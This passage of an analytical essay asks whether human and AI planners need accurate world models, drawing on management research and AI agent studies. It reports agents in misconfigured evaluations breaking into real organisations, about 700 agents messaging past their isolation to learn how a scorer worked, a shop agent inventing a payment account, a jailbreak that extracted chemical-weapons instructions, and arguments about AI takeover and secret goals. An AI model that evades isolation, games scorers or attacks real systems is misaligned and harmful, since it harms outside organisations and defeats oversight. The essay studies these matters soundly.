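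Sutcliffe and Weber also found that companies did better when their executives interpreted events positively but felt they had little control. An executive who sees an opportunity but doubts she can control the outcome has a reason to keep checking, as the successful mayors of Lohhausen did.

### How a crude picture can guide trial and error

Giovanni Gavetti and Daniel Levinthal (2000) used a computer simulation to work out why a rough picture might be enough. The problem they studied is that a firm's choices affect one another. Suppose a restaurant can be casual or formal, and cheap or expensive, with these profits:

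| | Cheap | Expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Casual | 7 | 2 |
| Formal | 2 | 10 |

An owner who starts with a cheap, casual restaurant and changes one thing at a time will never reach the best arrangement. Either making it formal or raising the prices cuts her profit from 7 to 2, so she reverses the change.

Now suppose she knows only that formal restaurants earn 6 on average and casual ones 4.5, and doesn't know that price matters. She opens a formal restaurant, perhaps with low prices, which earns 2. Then she tries raising the prices and earns 10. She chose the right type of restaurant using only the averages, and found the right price by trial and error.

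Gavetti and Levinthal's simulated firms had more choices to make. With ten yes-or-no choices, there are 1,024 possible firms. A manager whose picture includes only three of the choices sees eight kinds of firm, and knows the average profit of the 128 firms in each kind. She picks the kind with the best average and experiments with the other seven choices. Firms that used both a crude picture and trial and error did better than firms that used trial and error alone. Switching to a different crude picture could also help a firm by drawing attention to choices it had overlooked, although the firm lost some of what it had learned under the old picture.

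The managers' pictures in this simulation are crude, but each average is correct, like the salesman's £50 a call. If the restaurant owner had wrongly thought that casual places earned more, she would have opened one and ended up with 7 instead of 10. Even a true average can mislead. If expensive casual restaurants earned 6 instead of 2, casual ones would average 6.5, and an owner who relied on that figure and kept her restaurant casual would never find the option that earns 10. She also has to survive the bad first months and be able to change her prices at little expense. The simulation is a good reason to doubt version A, which demands accuracy throughout, but only for problems that allow this kind of experiment.

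Knowing more at the start doesn't always make the search easier, either. Posen, Martignoni and Lang (2013), in *Rubik's Dilemma*, ask whether firms with better knowledge also learn better afterwards, and note that strategy research is more cautious about this than popular managerial wisdom. Their title suggests the difficulty, since someone who has completed one face of a Rubik's cube usually has to break it up to solve the rest, and may be reluctant to. The wheel-builders who inherited a correct theory about the axle had a similar problem.

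### Failures that drop out of the record

Surveys of working managers still miss the firms that have already closed. An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 1,000 people start ambitious ventures. Of these, 900 have crude models of the world and succeed 2% of the time, and 100 have accurate models and succeed 10% of the time.

| | Ventures | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude model | 900 | 18 | 882 |
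| Accurate model | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 28 | 972 |

An accurate model made success five times as likely, but 18 of the 28 successes, or 64%, had crude models because so many people started with one. Someone who studied only the successes could naturally conclude that accuracy hardly matters, or even gets in the way. Nobody writes biographies of the people who failed, 91% of whom had crude models.

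There are nine crude ventures for every accurate one, and each crude venture is a fifth as likely to succeed, so the successes include 9 × 1/5 = 1.8 crude ventures for every accurate one. A historian who knows only the ratio among the successes can't work out the relative chance of success without also knowing the ratio among all the ventures attempted.

Jerker Denrell (2003) showed that the same gap in the record makes risky practices look good. For example, 100 cautious firms might each earn 5% a year, while half of 100 bold firms earn 15% and the other half lose 15% and close. The bold firms earn nothing on average, but a newcomer who looks at the firms still trading sees cautious ones earning 5% and bold ones earning 15%. If people with crude models also tend to be bold, as the overconfident finance chiefs seem to be, their models will look better than they are for this reason too.

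A striking success can even be a sign of poor judgment. Denrell and Christina Fang (2010) studied economists' forecasts in a *Wall Street Journal* survey and found that accurate predictions of extreme events tended to come from people with poor records overall. A forecaster who predicts a crash every year will eventually be right and become famous for it, despite the many wrong predictions.

Hindsight has the opposite effect. Starbuck and Milliken (1988) point out that people who write about management almost always assume that analyses of past events show how those events really unfolded. But people who know how a venture turned out tend to judge its founder's beliefs sensible if it succeeded and foolish if it failed. Suppose biographers of the 1,000 ventures wrongly classify the models of 6 of the 18 lucky founders as accurate, and those of 30 of the 90 unlucky but well-informed founders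 as inaccurate. Ventures labelled "accurate" would then seem to succeed 21% of the time and the others 1.3% of the time. Accuracy would appear to multiply the chance of success by sixteen, when it really multiplies it by five.

Historians who study only successes will therefore tend to underrate accuracy, while those who include failures but judge everyone's beliefs in hindsight may overrate it. To avoid both errors, researchers have to record people's beliefs before the outcome is known, then follow everyone, including those who fail. Hardly any of the evidence on long-range goals was collected this way.

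A single success, such as Honda's in America, still proves that a venture can succeed with a crude model. It can't show how often that happens, and adding more cases doesn't help much if they are all successes too. The expeditions of Narváez and de Soto add a few of the missing failures, but nobody knows how many others there were.

A person deciding whether to do more research before starting needs to know how often each approach succeeds. If she hears that most successful founders had crude models and skips the research, she cuts her chance of success from 10% to 2%. The difference nearly disappears if research is so slow that she could make five quick attempts in the time it would take to prepare one careful one. At 2% each, five attempts give her about a 9.6% chance of at least one success. This assumes that she can keep going after four failures, and that the attempts are independent,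 so that whatever made the first fail doesn't also make the others fail.

Someone affected by other people's ventures may care more about the number of successes than the rate. If all 1,000 ventures were attempted bank robberies, the police would face more successful robberies from the 900 with crude plans than from the 100 with accurate ones.

### The hiding hand

In 1967, after visiting development projects that the World Bank had financed, the economist Albert Hirschman proposed that some errors are necessary for success. He thought that people underestimate their ability to solve problems, so they take on hard tasks only if they also underestimate the difficulties. He called this the principle of the hiding hand, because something seems to hide the difficulties until it is too late to turn back.

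One of his examples was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh, built to use nearby bamboo. Soon after the mill opened, the bamboo flowered and died, as some species do every few decades. The managers found supplies elsewhere and started looking for faster-growing plants to replace the bamboo, and the mill ended up with more varied sources than its planners had imagined. If the planners had known about the flowering, they might never have built the mill.

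Hirschman studied only eleven projects. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2016) tested his idea on about 2,000, including dams, railways, roads and bridges. They compared each project's costs and benefits with the forecasts. If Hirschman was right, projects should often have cost more than planned but brought extra benefits that outweighed the overrun. This happened in roughly one project in five. In the others, planners usually underestimated the costs and overestimated the benefits, a pattern Flyvbjerg and Sunstein called the "malevolent hiding hand".

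Lavagnon Ika (2018), a project management scholar, replied that the test was aimed at a straw man. Hirschman cared about what people learned to do while solving unexpected problems and about effects that take many years to appear, and comparing a project's results with its original forecast captures neither.

The comparison with forecasts has another weakness, because a project can fall short of its forecast and still be worth building. Suppose a government approves only projects that promise benefits of at least one and a half times their cost. Planners forecast that a dam will cost $100 million and bring in $220 million. It actually costs $150 million and brings in $200 million. The dam counts against Hirschman in the test because its costs were higher than forecast and its benefits lower. But it made $50 million, and an accurate forecast would have stopped it. Conversely, a railway that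 costs $40 million more than planned and brings in $80 million more counts in his favour, even if the government would have approved it anyway on the true figures.

The test is strong evidence against the more comforting part of Hirschman's idea, that ingenuity generally makes up for what the planners didn't know. It doesn't settle whether ignorance ever leads people into worthwhile projects they would otherwise have refused. The real record is probably worse than the data suggest, because a project that runs out of money halfway has no benefits to compare with a forecast.

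A low forecast can also be deliberate. In earlier work, Flyvbjerg argued that promoters of public works often understate costs to win approval. If he is right, some of these projects went ahead because the people paying for them had a false model, while the planners had an accurate one and kept it to themselves.

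## Tests of AI agents whose models of the world are faulty

Flyvbjerg could not be sure whether a low forecast was a mistake or a tactic, because he could not observe what the planners believed. Researchers studying an AI system can repeat a task hundreds of times, record every move, and sometimes examine or alter the system's internals. This should make it easier to learn whether the system succeeds because of its model of the world or despite it, although the results are often less clear than they first appear.

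### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, on taxi trips through Manhattan. Each trip consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The networks never saw a map and learned only to predict the next turn. One network, trained on shortest routes, gave legal directions for 99% of new trips, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible.

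The researchers then checked whether the directions were consistent with any single map. If two taxis are at the same corner and have the same destination, the same turns are legal from then on, however each taxi got there. The shortest-route network passed this test only 10% of the time, while a network trained on random wanderings passed 50% of the time. The map that best fitted the second network's directions included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. A few random slips could not explain this, because correct directions with random errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

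These networks had seemingly incoherent models and planned successfully only as long as nothing unexpected happened. That makes them weaker evidence than they first seemed against version C (that a planner needs at least a coherent model). Vafa and colleagues next forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's choice with the legal turn it rated lowest, always leaving a way to reach the destination. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of the shortest-route network's trips that were legal fell from 99% to 66%. The routes it had trained on averaged just under 40 turns. About two-thirds of trips that long would have had no detour, so a single detour was apparently enough to ruin almost any trip.

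The random-walk network handled detours much better. Even with a 75% chance of a detour at each turn, 51% of its trips remained legal. It had trained on far more trips, and their random routes included corners that no sensible route would pass.

Marcus takes failures like these as evidence that such systems lack a dependable world model. But *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) looked inside the random-walk network and found a good map. Nearly every intersection had its own recognisable signal. When the researchers changed that signal to "move" the taxi to a corner beside its destination, the network could give the right turn for that corner, so it was using the signal to navigate. They also found a "goal compass", a signal for the direction of the destination. Without it, the network still gave legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant places.

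The network stores more than 4,500 intersections in a space too small to keep their signals fully separate. On long trips, when the taxi is still far from its destination, the signal for its true position weakens, and the signal for another corner can become stronger. The network hardly ever met this situation in training. It then gives a turn that would be legal somewhere else. Strengthening the right signal or removing the interference prevented many of these errors. Repeatedly mistaking the taxi's position can therefore produce directions that fit no possible city, even if the underlying map is perfect.

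Many of the network's errors are harmless because it represents corners with the same legal turns similarly. If it confuses two of these corners, its next turn is still legal, and it can often recover its position a few moves later. Value equivalence describes this kind of error.

Beckmann and colleagues therefore weaken the best-known example of success with an incoherent map, much as Battaglia's theory weakened the evidence from people's drawings of moving balls. Their result does not extend to the shortest-route network, which may really have had no usable map and was also the one that could fail after a single detour. Either way, the theorem of Richens and colleagues is not contradicted, since it concerns agents that are competent at a wide range of long goals.

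### Planetary orbits

A network can also make accurate predictions without learning the laws behind what it predicts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it further on a small number of examples of the gravitational force on a planet and asked it to predict the rest. This should be easy for a network that has learned Newton's laws, but the transformer's predictions were poor. The formula that best fitted them made no physical sense and changed with the sample of solar systems.

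Like Kepler, the network predicted orbits without Newton's laws, so lacking them did not matter for its original task. It mattered when the task changed, just as the error in the acid theory of scurvy mattered when the navy switched to a different juice. In Vafa and colleagues' tests, networks whose guesses better fitted the underlying structure were also better at learning new tasks that relied on it.

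More data does not seem to be a simple cure. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the forces did not emerge even after training on 20 billion tokens (the small units into which such networks divide data), and says the reason is unclear. The taxi case suggests some caution here, however, because Vafa and colleagues tested the orbit network on a new task, and a network can do badly on a task despite containing something useful for it.

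### When better predictions made worse plans

The taxi and orbit networks only predict what comes next. With LeWorldModel, which learns from video, a separate planner tries many series of actions in the learned model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. In LeWorldModel's simplest test, a dot has to move around two rooms joined by a door.

Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, rebuilt the system and compared two of the rebuilt versions with the original release. In the table, a prediction error of 1 means that the model predicts no better than assuming that nothing moves. The near goals are 25 video frames ahead, and the distant goals are 100 frames ahead.

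| Version | One-step prediction error | Near goals reached in 50 steps | Distant goals reached in 50 steps | Distant goals reached in 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early version | 0.83 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Original authors' version | 0.41 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.12 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random moves | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

The more accurate versions did better on near goals, but the least accurate version did best on distant goals by a wide margin. The two more accurate versions overshot so badly that after 50 steps they were, on average, farther from the goal than a dot that had moved at random. Extra time hardly helped them, but it let the least accurate version reach many more goals.

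One possible explanation, which Singh suggests but has not tested, is that an accurate model leads the planner to favor large moves, since the planner scores a plan only by where it ends. The least accurate version also predicts from one past frame, while the other two use three, so the number of frames could explain the difference. Several of that version's training settings differed too.

The study covers one task, with one training run for each version and 50 attempts for each figure, so it may prove little, as another of Singh's results shows. At matched distances, one version reached 39 percentage points more goals in the dot's own room than in the other room. The gap shrank to 13 points when Singh corrected the scale of the actions, and a different version showed no clear gap.

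The experiment is weak evidence that inaccuracy helps a planner, but it does show that the model with the lowest average error isn't necessarily the best one for long plans. This can happen because a model's errors only harm planning when they affect which plan the planner chooses.

### Agents with a perfect simulator

An agent could avoid the problem of a faulty model if it had a perfect one to consult. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI models an exact copy of their environment, where they could try any action before acting. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling through a hole and pushing boxes onto targets.

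With the simulator available, average success rose slightly for two of the nine models, stayed the same for one and fell for six. GPT-5, the strongest model without the simulator, rose from 47% to 48%. Llama-4-Maverick fell from 35% to 27%, although it used the simulator in nearly every task. Most of the others used it much less. GPT-5 used it in 21% of tasks, and one small model in 7%. When the researchers made agents simulate each action before taking it, the results got even worse.

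Agents often went round in loops or kept revising their plans without making progress. They also tended to simulate only the action they already favoured, and so missed better ones. Agents that consulted the simulator more often failed more often, though this could be because hard tasks prompted more consultation. Some of the losses may simply come from a limit on turns. In Qian and colleagues' procedure, each simulated action uses up a turn, which leaves fewer for acting.

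Like Lawson's volunteers, who made mistakes about bicycles with a real one in front of them, these agents had accurate information available but did not ask the right questions. The study therefore shows that an accurate model is not enough for success, but it provides much less evidence about whether an agent needs one. None of the AI models tested had been specially trained to use the simulator, and none came from Anthropic or Google.

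### Wrong expectations in the middle of a plan

An agent might issue a command to open a door, wrongly assume that it opened, and plan its next five steps around walking through it. In *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, Song and Cai (2026) studied how such mistakes spread. Their tasks consist of connected jobs, some of which have to wait for others. At each step, the agent predicts which jobs its action will complete, start or cause to fail, and the researchers compare these predictions with what happens.

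In live tests, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, got 17.6% of these predictions wrong but finished every task. This is probably because the agent learned the true state of the task after each action, so a false expectation could last only until the next observation. In another live test, where the agent had to find a path through a network of facts, it got 89% of its predictions wrong but still succeeded 83% of the time.

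The perfect score calls for some caution, because Song and Cai give an overall figure that counts only completed runs, and elsewhere they report 75.5% success for the same model in live runs of one of the four kinds of task. Even at the lower figure, an agent that is wrong about roughly one prediction in six can still finish most of its work.

Song and Cai also added a small trained model that checks the agent's predictions and prompts the agent to reconsider when the two disagree. In the live tests, this cut the error rate from 17.6% to 3.5%, but the success rate was already 100% without the added model.

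Most of their other results come from a program that imitates GPT-4o-mini. In these simulated runs, the error rate rose from 24% at the first step to 39% at the tenth, and the checker raised the success rate from 67% to 84%. A planner that relied only on the trained model made far fewer false predictions than the language agent (6% compared with about 20%) but finished slightly fewer tasks. These figures are weaker evidence than those from live runs, because the imitation shows how errors spread only if it responds to them as the real agent does.

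### Agents with a faulty guide

Sometimes the error comes from outside the agent. *Beyond Blind Following* (Fu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIRAGE, a set of tests in which agents receive written guides with known faults. Every task can still be solved. The results below are for GPT-4.1-mini, the best of the five models tested on these tasks.

| Guide | Finding the way in a village | Winning a dungeon game |
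|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 70% |
| Contains false details | 72% | 12% |
| Made out of date by a change in the world | 65% | 42% |
| No guide | 30% | 16% |

A false guide was much better than no guide in the village, but no better and possibly worse in the dungeon. The difference fits version B, because the dungeon has a bottleneck step. The player must make a weapon that works against the final enemy, and the false guides' recipes produced no usable weapon. In the village, a traveller who goes the wrong way can look around and try another road.

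Five people attempted some of the same tasks. With false guides, they succeeded 72% of the time in the village, the same as the AI agent, but 44% of the time in the dungeon, where the agent succeeded 12% of the time. The human figures are rough, because the group was small and did better in the dungeon with a vague guide than with a correct one.

Agents often missed obvious ways to recover. In one cooking task, the guide told the agent to pick corn on the farm, where the corn was not yet ripe. The agent found corn in the shop but refused to buy it, because the guide had said to get it from the farm. Fu and colleagues tried warning agents that a guide might contain errors. In a cooking task where ingredients had gone missing, the warning raised success from 48% to 60%. With a correct guide, it lowered success from 65% to 58%, and the warned agents sometimes abandoned good advice. The models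 tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle both situations better.

### Running a shop

All of these tasks are small and confined. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents, tried something closer to a long-range goal. They put Claude Sonnet 3.7, one of Anthropic's models, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people filled the shelves.

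The shop lost money. Anthropic's report, *Project Vend*, describes how the agent sold metal cubes for less than they cost and told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Staff talked it into one discount after another. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were staff, it announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it resumed within days.

The agent recovered from its strangest error. At the end of March it described a conversation with someone who did not exist, and the next day it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer. It then noticed that the date was 1 April, and its notes recorded a meeting at which Anthropic's security staff told it that the whole thing was an April Fool's joke. The meeting never took place, but the agent then went back to normal, and its false belief about the meeting appears to have helped. Anthropic could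 not fully explain why the episode began or ended.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models ran the business with better tools. Their stock records showed what each item had cost, and they had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic partly credited the procedures, which fits Mezias and Starbuck's advice to design organisations that tolerate error. People still had to catch some errors. The agents were once ready to agree a fixed price for a future delivery of onions, a kind of contract that American law forbids.

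Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the business, called Vending-Bench. In the first version, from February 2025, the agent started with $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, but its worst run ended with less than $500. Collapses often began when the agent wrongly assumed that goods had arrived on the expected day. It tried to put them in the machine and failed, when it only needed to wait. In one run the agent decided that the business had closed. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime.

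Players of the beer game forgot about orders still on their way, while these agents counted them too early. Both mistakes concerned the timing of goods in transit, and both did disproportionate damage. But the agents' mistake was easier to correct, because they would have found the goods by checking again the next day.

A harder version followed in November 2025, with a full simulated year of trading, dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was finishing the year with about $8,000 on average. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. The agent could survive a year of routine setbacks and make a profit, but by that estimate it earned far less than it could have.

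### Longer tasks and unfamiliar games

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be before an agent's chance of completing it falls to half. It defines a task's length as the time skilled people take to do it, and most of its tasks are in software. In May 2026 METR estimated this "time horizon" at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It was about an hour for Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model that ran the first shop.

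METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything above 16 hours, and it did not regard the figures it published in June as robust. The hours refer to how long a person would need, and the agent may take more or less time. They also don't directly measure how accurate the agent's world model is. If a task has a hundred steps and any error causes failure, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing must get each step right about 99.3% of the time. If the agent can test its work and fix mistakes, as programmers do when they run their code, it can finish just as often while making many more errors along the way. A long horizon in software could therefore come from accuracy, good use of feedback, or both.

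ARC-AGI-3, a test by the ARC Prize Foundation, shows more about how agents learn an unfamiliar environment. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out what each action does and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in September.

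The foundation obtained those last figures with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model keeps in view. The model was the same, so much of its apparent inability to learn the games must have come from how it kept track of what it had seen. Agents can now build a working model of at least some environments that are new to them, although these games are small and a failed experiment in one does little harm.

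### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026, some agents also attacked organisations outside their tests. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations that were configured incorrectly. Earlier that month, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, after exchanging messages that their isolation should have prevented.

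METR judged that the main purpose of the attack was to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Agents with that purpose were correctly treating their situation as an evaluation. But we can't tell from that purpose alone whether they took Hugging Face's systems for part of the test or recognised that the systems belonged to someone else.

The breaches that Anthropic disclosed are not clear examples of agents succeeding with a false picture of their situation either. A faulty configuration can make a real organisation look like a simulated target, but an agent that knew its target was real could also have broken in.

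The organisations would have suffered the same breach in either case. To break into a network, an agent has to be right about how the network works, but not about whether it is real. An agent that wrongly believes it is in a simulation may have one less reason to stop.

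## Whether the human precedent carries over to AI planners

Nobody has yet tested whether an AI system with a faulty model could carry out a plan lasting years, so people who worry about such plans have turned to the human record. Their argument goes like this:

1. People have reached distant goals with poor models of the world.
2. A planner therefore doesn't need a good model to reach a distant goal.
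3. The faults in AI systems' models are therefore no assurance that those systems can't carry out long, harmful plans.

Whether claim 2 follows from claim 1 depends on what "good" means. If it means accurate throughout (version A), one sound case, such as Honda's success in America, is enough. If it means accurate at the bottleneck steps (version B), Honda's case is not enough, because the firm did know how to build a light engine cheaply. If it means free of contradictions (version C), the case hardly helps, because the beliefs of Honda's managers seem to have been wrong but consistent.

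The argument also assumes that an AI system will have access to whatever compensated for people's errors. Honda's managers had the right machine in the warehouse and time to discover it, but an AI planner may not be as lucky. However, claim 3 could be true even if claim 2 is false, because the faults may not last.

### LeCun and Marcus on missing models

Few people have argued outright that faulty models make AI systems safe, though LeCun comes close. In 2024 he wrote on social media that before anyone rushed to control AI much smarter than people, somebody needed at least a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He holds that planning requires a model that predicts the results of actions, and that language models lack one. In his lecture at Brown University in April 2026, he called today's systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". Gamble, in *AI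 for the Real World*, quotes him as saying that predicting consequences is the only way to build a reliable agent. That summer, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he still said that language models were essentially useless for video and sensor signals from industry.

LeCun has a commercial interest in this view, since his company has raised over $1 billion to develop world models. His claim is also about reliability. An agent that fails nine times out of ten is a bad product, but it could still do great harm the one time it succeeds. LeCun said at Brown that producing actions without being able to predict their consequences "might be dangerous".

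Some evidence counts against him. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) describes research in which language models distinguished commonplace events from improbable, impossible and nonsensical ones. But recognising that an event is impossible is much easier than predicting what one's own action will do. The recent scores on ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence, because an unfamiliar game is hard to win without learning what one's moves do.

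Marcus defines a world model more strictly, as a "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representation of a set of things in some part of the world. An ant has one in this sense because it keeps track of its position as it wanders and can then head straight home. Marcus doubts that a function that only predicts the next state would be enough for human-level AI. A system could therefore meet LeCun's definition but not Marcus's.

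Marcus's main complaint is instability. ChatGPT once described the American actor Harry Shearer as British, although information about where he grew up is on thousands of web pages, and Marcus says it may call him American on another day. He regards this as a safety problem. Anthropic instructs Claude not to help anyone make chemical weapons, but a researcher used a simple trick to get it to produce pages of instructions for making them. Marcus argues that this happened because the system can't connect the words of the rule to a model of biology or of the conversation. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he says he wouldn't entrust the future of humanity to a system that can't do arithmetic.

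A system that can't keep to a rule is dangerous even without a long-range goal, just as a careless employee is. So someone could agree with Marcus about the danger and still think unstable models make a long, deliberate plan less likely.

### Kokotajlo's conquerors

In 2020 Kokotajlo used the conquests of Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque to answer people who thought that an AI system could take over the world only if it was more powerful than everyone else combined. He argued that the three men had conquered large regions despite few resources, only moderately better technology, infighting, and very little initial data about the places they invaded. He suggested that an AI system that escaped from its training environment knowing little about the world could likewise be dangerous if it was good at learning.

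Kokotajlo did not think weapons alone explained the conquests. He doubted that 500 local warriors would have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and left, although they knew the country far better than the Spanish did. He guessed that experience made the difference. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for about a century. On this account, the conquerors were ignorant of Mexico or India but knew how a small force could overpower a larger one. Their success is therefore good evidence against version A but not against version B.

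One critic replied that European diseases had destroyed the American empires, so the lesson for AI was about pandemics. Kokotajlo answered that disease had not helped Albuquerque, and that Cortés would still have been hugely outnumbered if smallpox had cut his enemies' strength by 90%. The critic thought this understated the damage, because a society that loses 90% of its people may be unable to command an army. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests happen in times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading several histories.

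He seems to be right about the early part of the Mexican campaign, since Cortés had won over the Tlaxcalans before smallpox arrived. The caveat fits Peru better, where an epidemic had set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Keeping the caveat would weaken the argument about AI only a little, because wars and political crises are common.

Kokotajlo also anticipated the objection that he had picked convenient examples. He argued that three such conquerors from the same corner of Europe within a generation could hardly be a coincidence, and he had guessed that there would be a third before he had heard of Albuquerque. His guess is a fair test of whether such conquests were common, but it doesn't show how many people attempted them, because a search for successes leaves out the failures. He wrote that the conquistadors had not failed often, but Narváez and de Soto both failed.

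### Barak and Edelman on the limits of planning

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that AI systems will surpass people in many technical fields, but doubt that they will be much better than people at long-range strategy.

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design or a scientific paper. A goal is long-term if nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until it has played out, as with a plan for a company's next decade. They argue that AI could take control only if a powerful system had long-term goals and systems with only short-term goals were much weaker in several key fields. Otherwise people could defend themselves with the short-term systems. They doubt that a firm run by an AI chief executive would have much of an edge over a competitor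 with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

Their main reason is that the world is chaotic. Small errors grow, so a forecast gets worse the further ahead it reaches, until it is no better than a simple rule such as "expect the average temperature for the time of year".

For example, suppose errors double every day and a forecast becomes worthless when its error reaches 1. A person starts with an error of 0.001. An AI system measures everything a thousand times more accurately, so it starts with an error of 0.000001.

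| Days ahead | Person's error | AI system's error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.00003 |
| 10 | worthless | 0.001 |
| 15 | worthless | 0.03 |
| 20 | worthless | worthless |

Measuring a thousand times more accurately only extends the forecast from ten days to twenty, so an AI system with better measurements still can't predict what will happen in a month any better than a person can.

Barak and Edelman also cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests, where the average is about 5. Doctors scored 7.4, economists 7.0, and lawyers and judges 6.8. Heads of firms with at least 250 employees scored 6.7, members of parliament 6.4 and mayors 6.2. The heads of large firms earned about three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman reason that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders should come from the top 0.1% of scores, but the average head of a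 large firm was only in about the top fifth.

These figures show who gets a job but don't measure how well they do it. Heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees scored only 5.8, so the skill may matter more in bigger firms. Edelman, replying to comments on the essay, agreed that this could be its weakest point. He said good evidence on how intelligence affects long-term planning is very hard to find, and that this was a major reason for his uncertainty about the whole thesis.

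Critics also objected to the argument from chaos. They argued that wealth and technology accumulate, so whoever has more of both will probably be better placed whatever happens, even though nobody can predict details such as the weather in Paris on a given day in 2040. Barak answered that simple rules already capture the predictable part of the future, so extra skill adds little. That seems right for trends such as economic growth, but less so for inventions, because extending a trend doesn't produce an invention.

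Another objection was that a planner may need to see only slightly further ahead than its rivals. In the table, the AI system can predict events between days 10 and 20 while the person can't, and an army with that advantage could choose when to attack. A reader also commented on Barak and Edelman's essay that an AI system needs to find only one strategy that gives it a large advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such strategy exists.

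### How the argument from chaos cuts both ways

If Barak and Edelman are right about chaos, no planner can have the accurate model of the distant future that version A requires. People already make long plans without one. An AI system with a crude long-range model would be at no disadvantage against human strategists, because their models would be just as crude.

The argument therefore implies that limited foresight wouldn't necessarily stop an AI system from carrying out a long plan, so we can't take comfort in that limit. It also implies, more reassuringly, that even a system with an excellent model would gain little from it over long periods.

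This is comforting only to the extent that ordinary planners aren't dangerous. Edelman asks why an AI system without superior long-range planning would be more likely to take over the world than ambitious people with the same short-term AI tools. He thinks coordination, mutual deterrence and other restraints on human rivals could also restrain an AI system that is not much more capable than people are. But Cortés conquered the Aztec Empire, and nothing suggests that he could foresee events a year ahead better than Montezuma could.

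The argument from chaos does not refute Version B, because a planner who can predict only ten days ahead still has to be right about the crucial steps within those ten days.

Barak, who now works at OpenAI as well as Harvard, has since come to expect more of AI systems. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he predicted that their technical capabilities would reach "AGI level" (roughly, human level in every area) within two to four years. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he wrote that more capable models were also better aligned with what people want, but that alignment was not improving fast enough to match the higher stakes.

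*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026) argues that current AI systems can clearly conceive and execute long-term plans. Its example is an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. A summary of the model's reasoning ran to 125 pages.

A mathematical result, however, is a short-term goal by the 2022 essay's definition, because mathematicians can check it on its own merits. The example is evidence that a system can keep a very long argument consistent, which matters for version C, but not that the system could run a company for ten years or outwit people trying to stop it.

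Barak still thinks a takeover is fairly unlikely, though he doesn't rule it out. His main reason is now what he calls "bounded misalignment", meaning that a system may cheat at its task or pursue it too eagerly, but does not pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. This reason concerns AI systems' goals, so it doesn't depend on how accurate their mental models are. Barak acknowledges that secret goals could emerge in more capable systems.

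### Stable errors and shifting ones

Victorian doctors blamed disease on bad air for decades, so Parliament could fund years of sewer-building based on that belief. If Marcus is right, nobody could count on a language model to hold even a false belief for that long.

Inconsistency can do more damage than error when the parts of a plan have to fit together. Suppose ten steps depend on the day of a delivery, and each time an agent needs the day, it has a 90% chance of saying Tuesday and otherwise says Wednesday. The chance that all ten steps assume the same day is about 35%. An agent that always says Tuesday will make ten arrangements that fit together, and if the delivery is due on Wednesday, it can move them all by a day.

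But the inconsistent agent could also write "Tuesday" in a file and look it up each time. People manage their own inconsistency this way, with diaries and contracts. GPT-6 Astra scored very differently with two harnesses, which suggests that record-keeping can make a big difference to an AI agent too.

It is also unclear how incoherent language models are. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a fierce debate over whether language models rely on memorised examples, brittle shortcuts, or something like the robust models that people seem to use.

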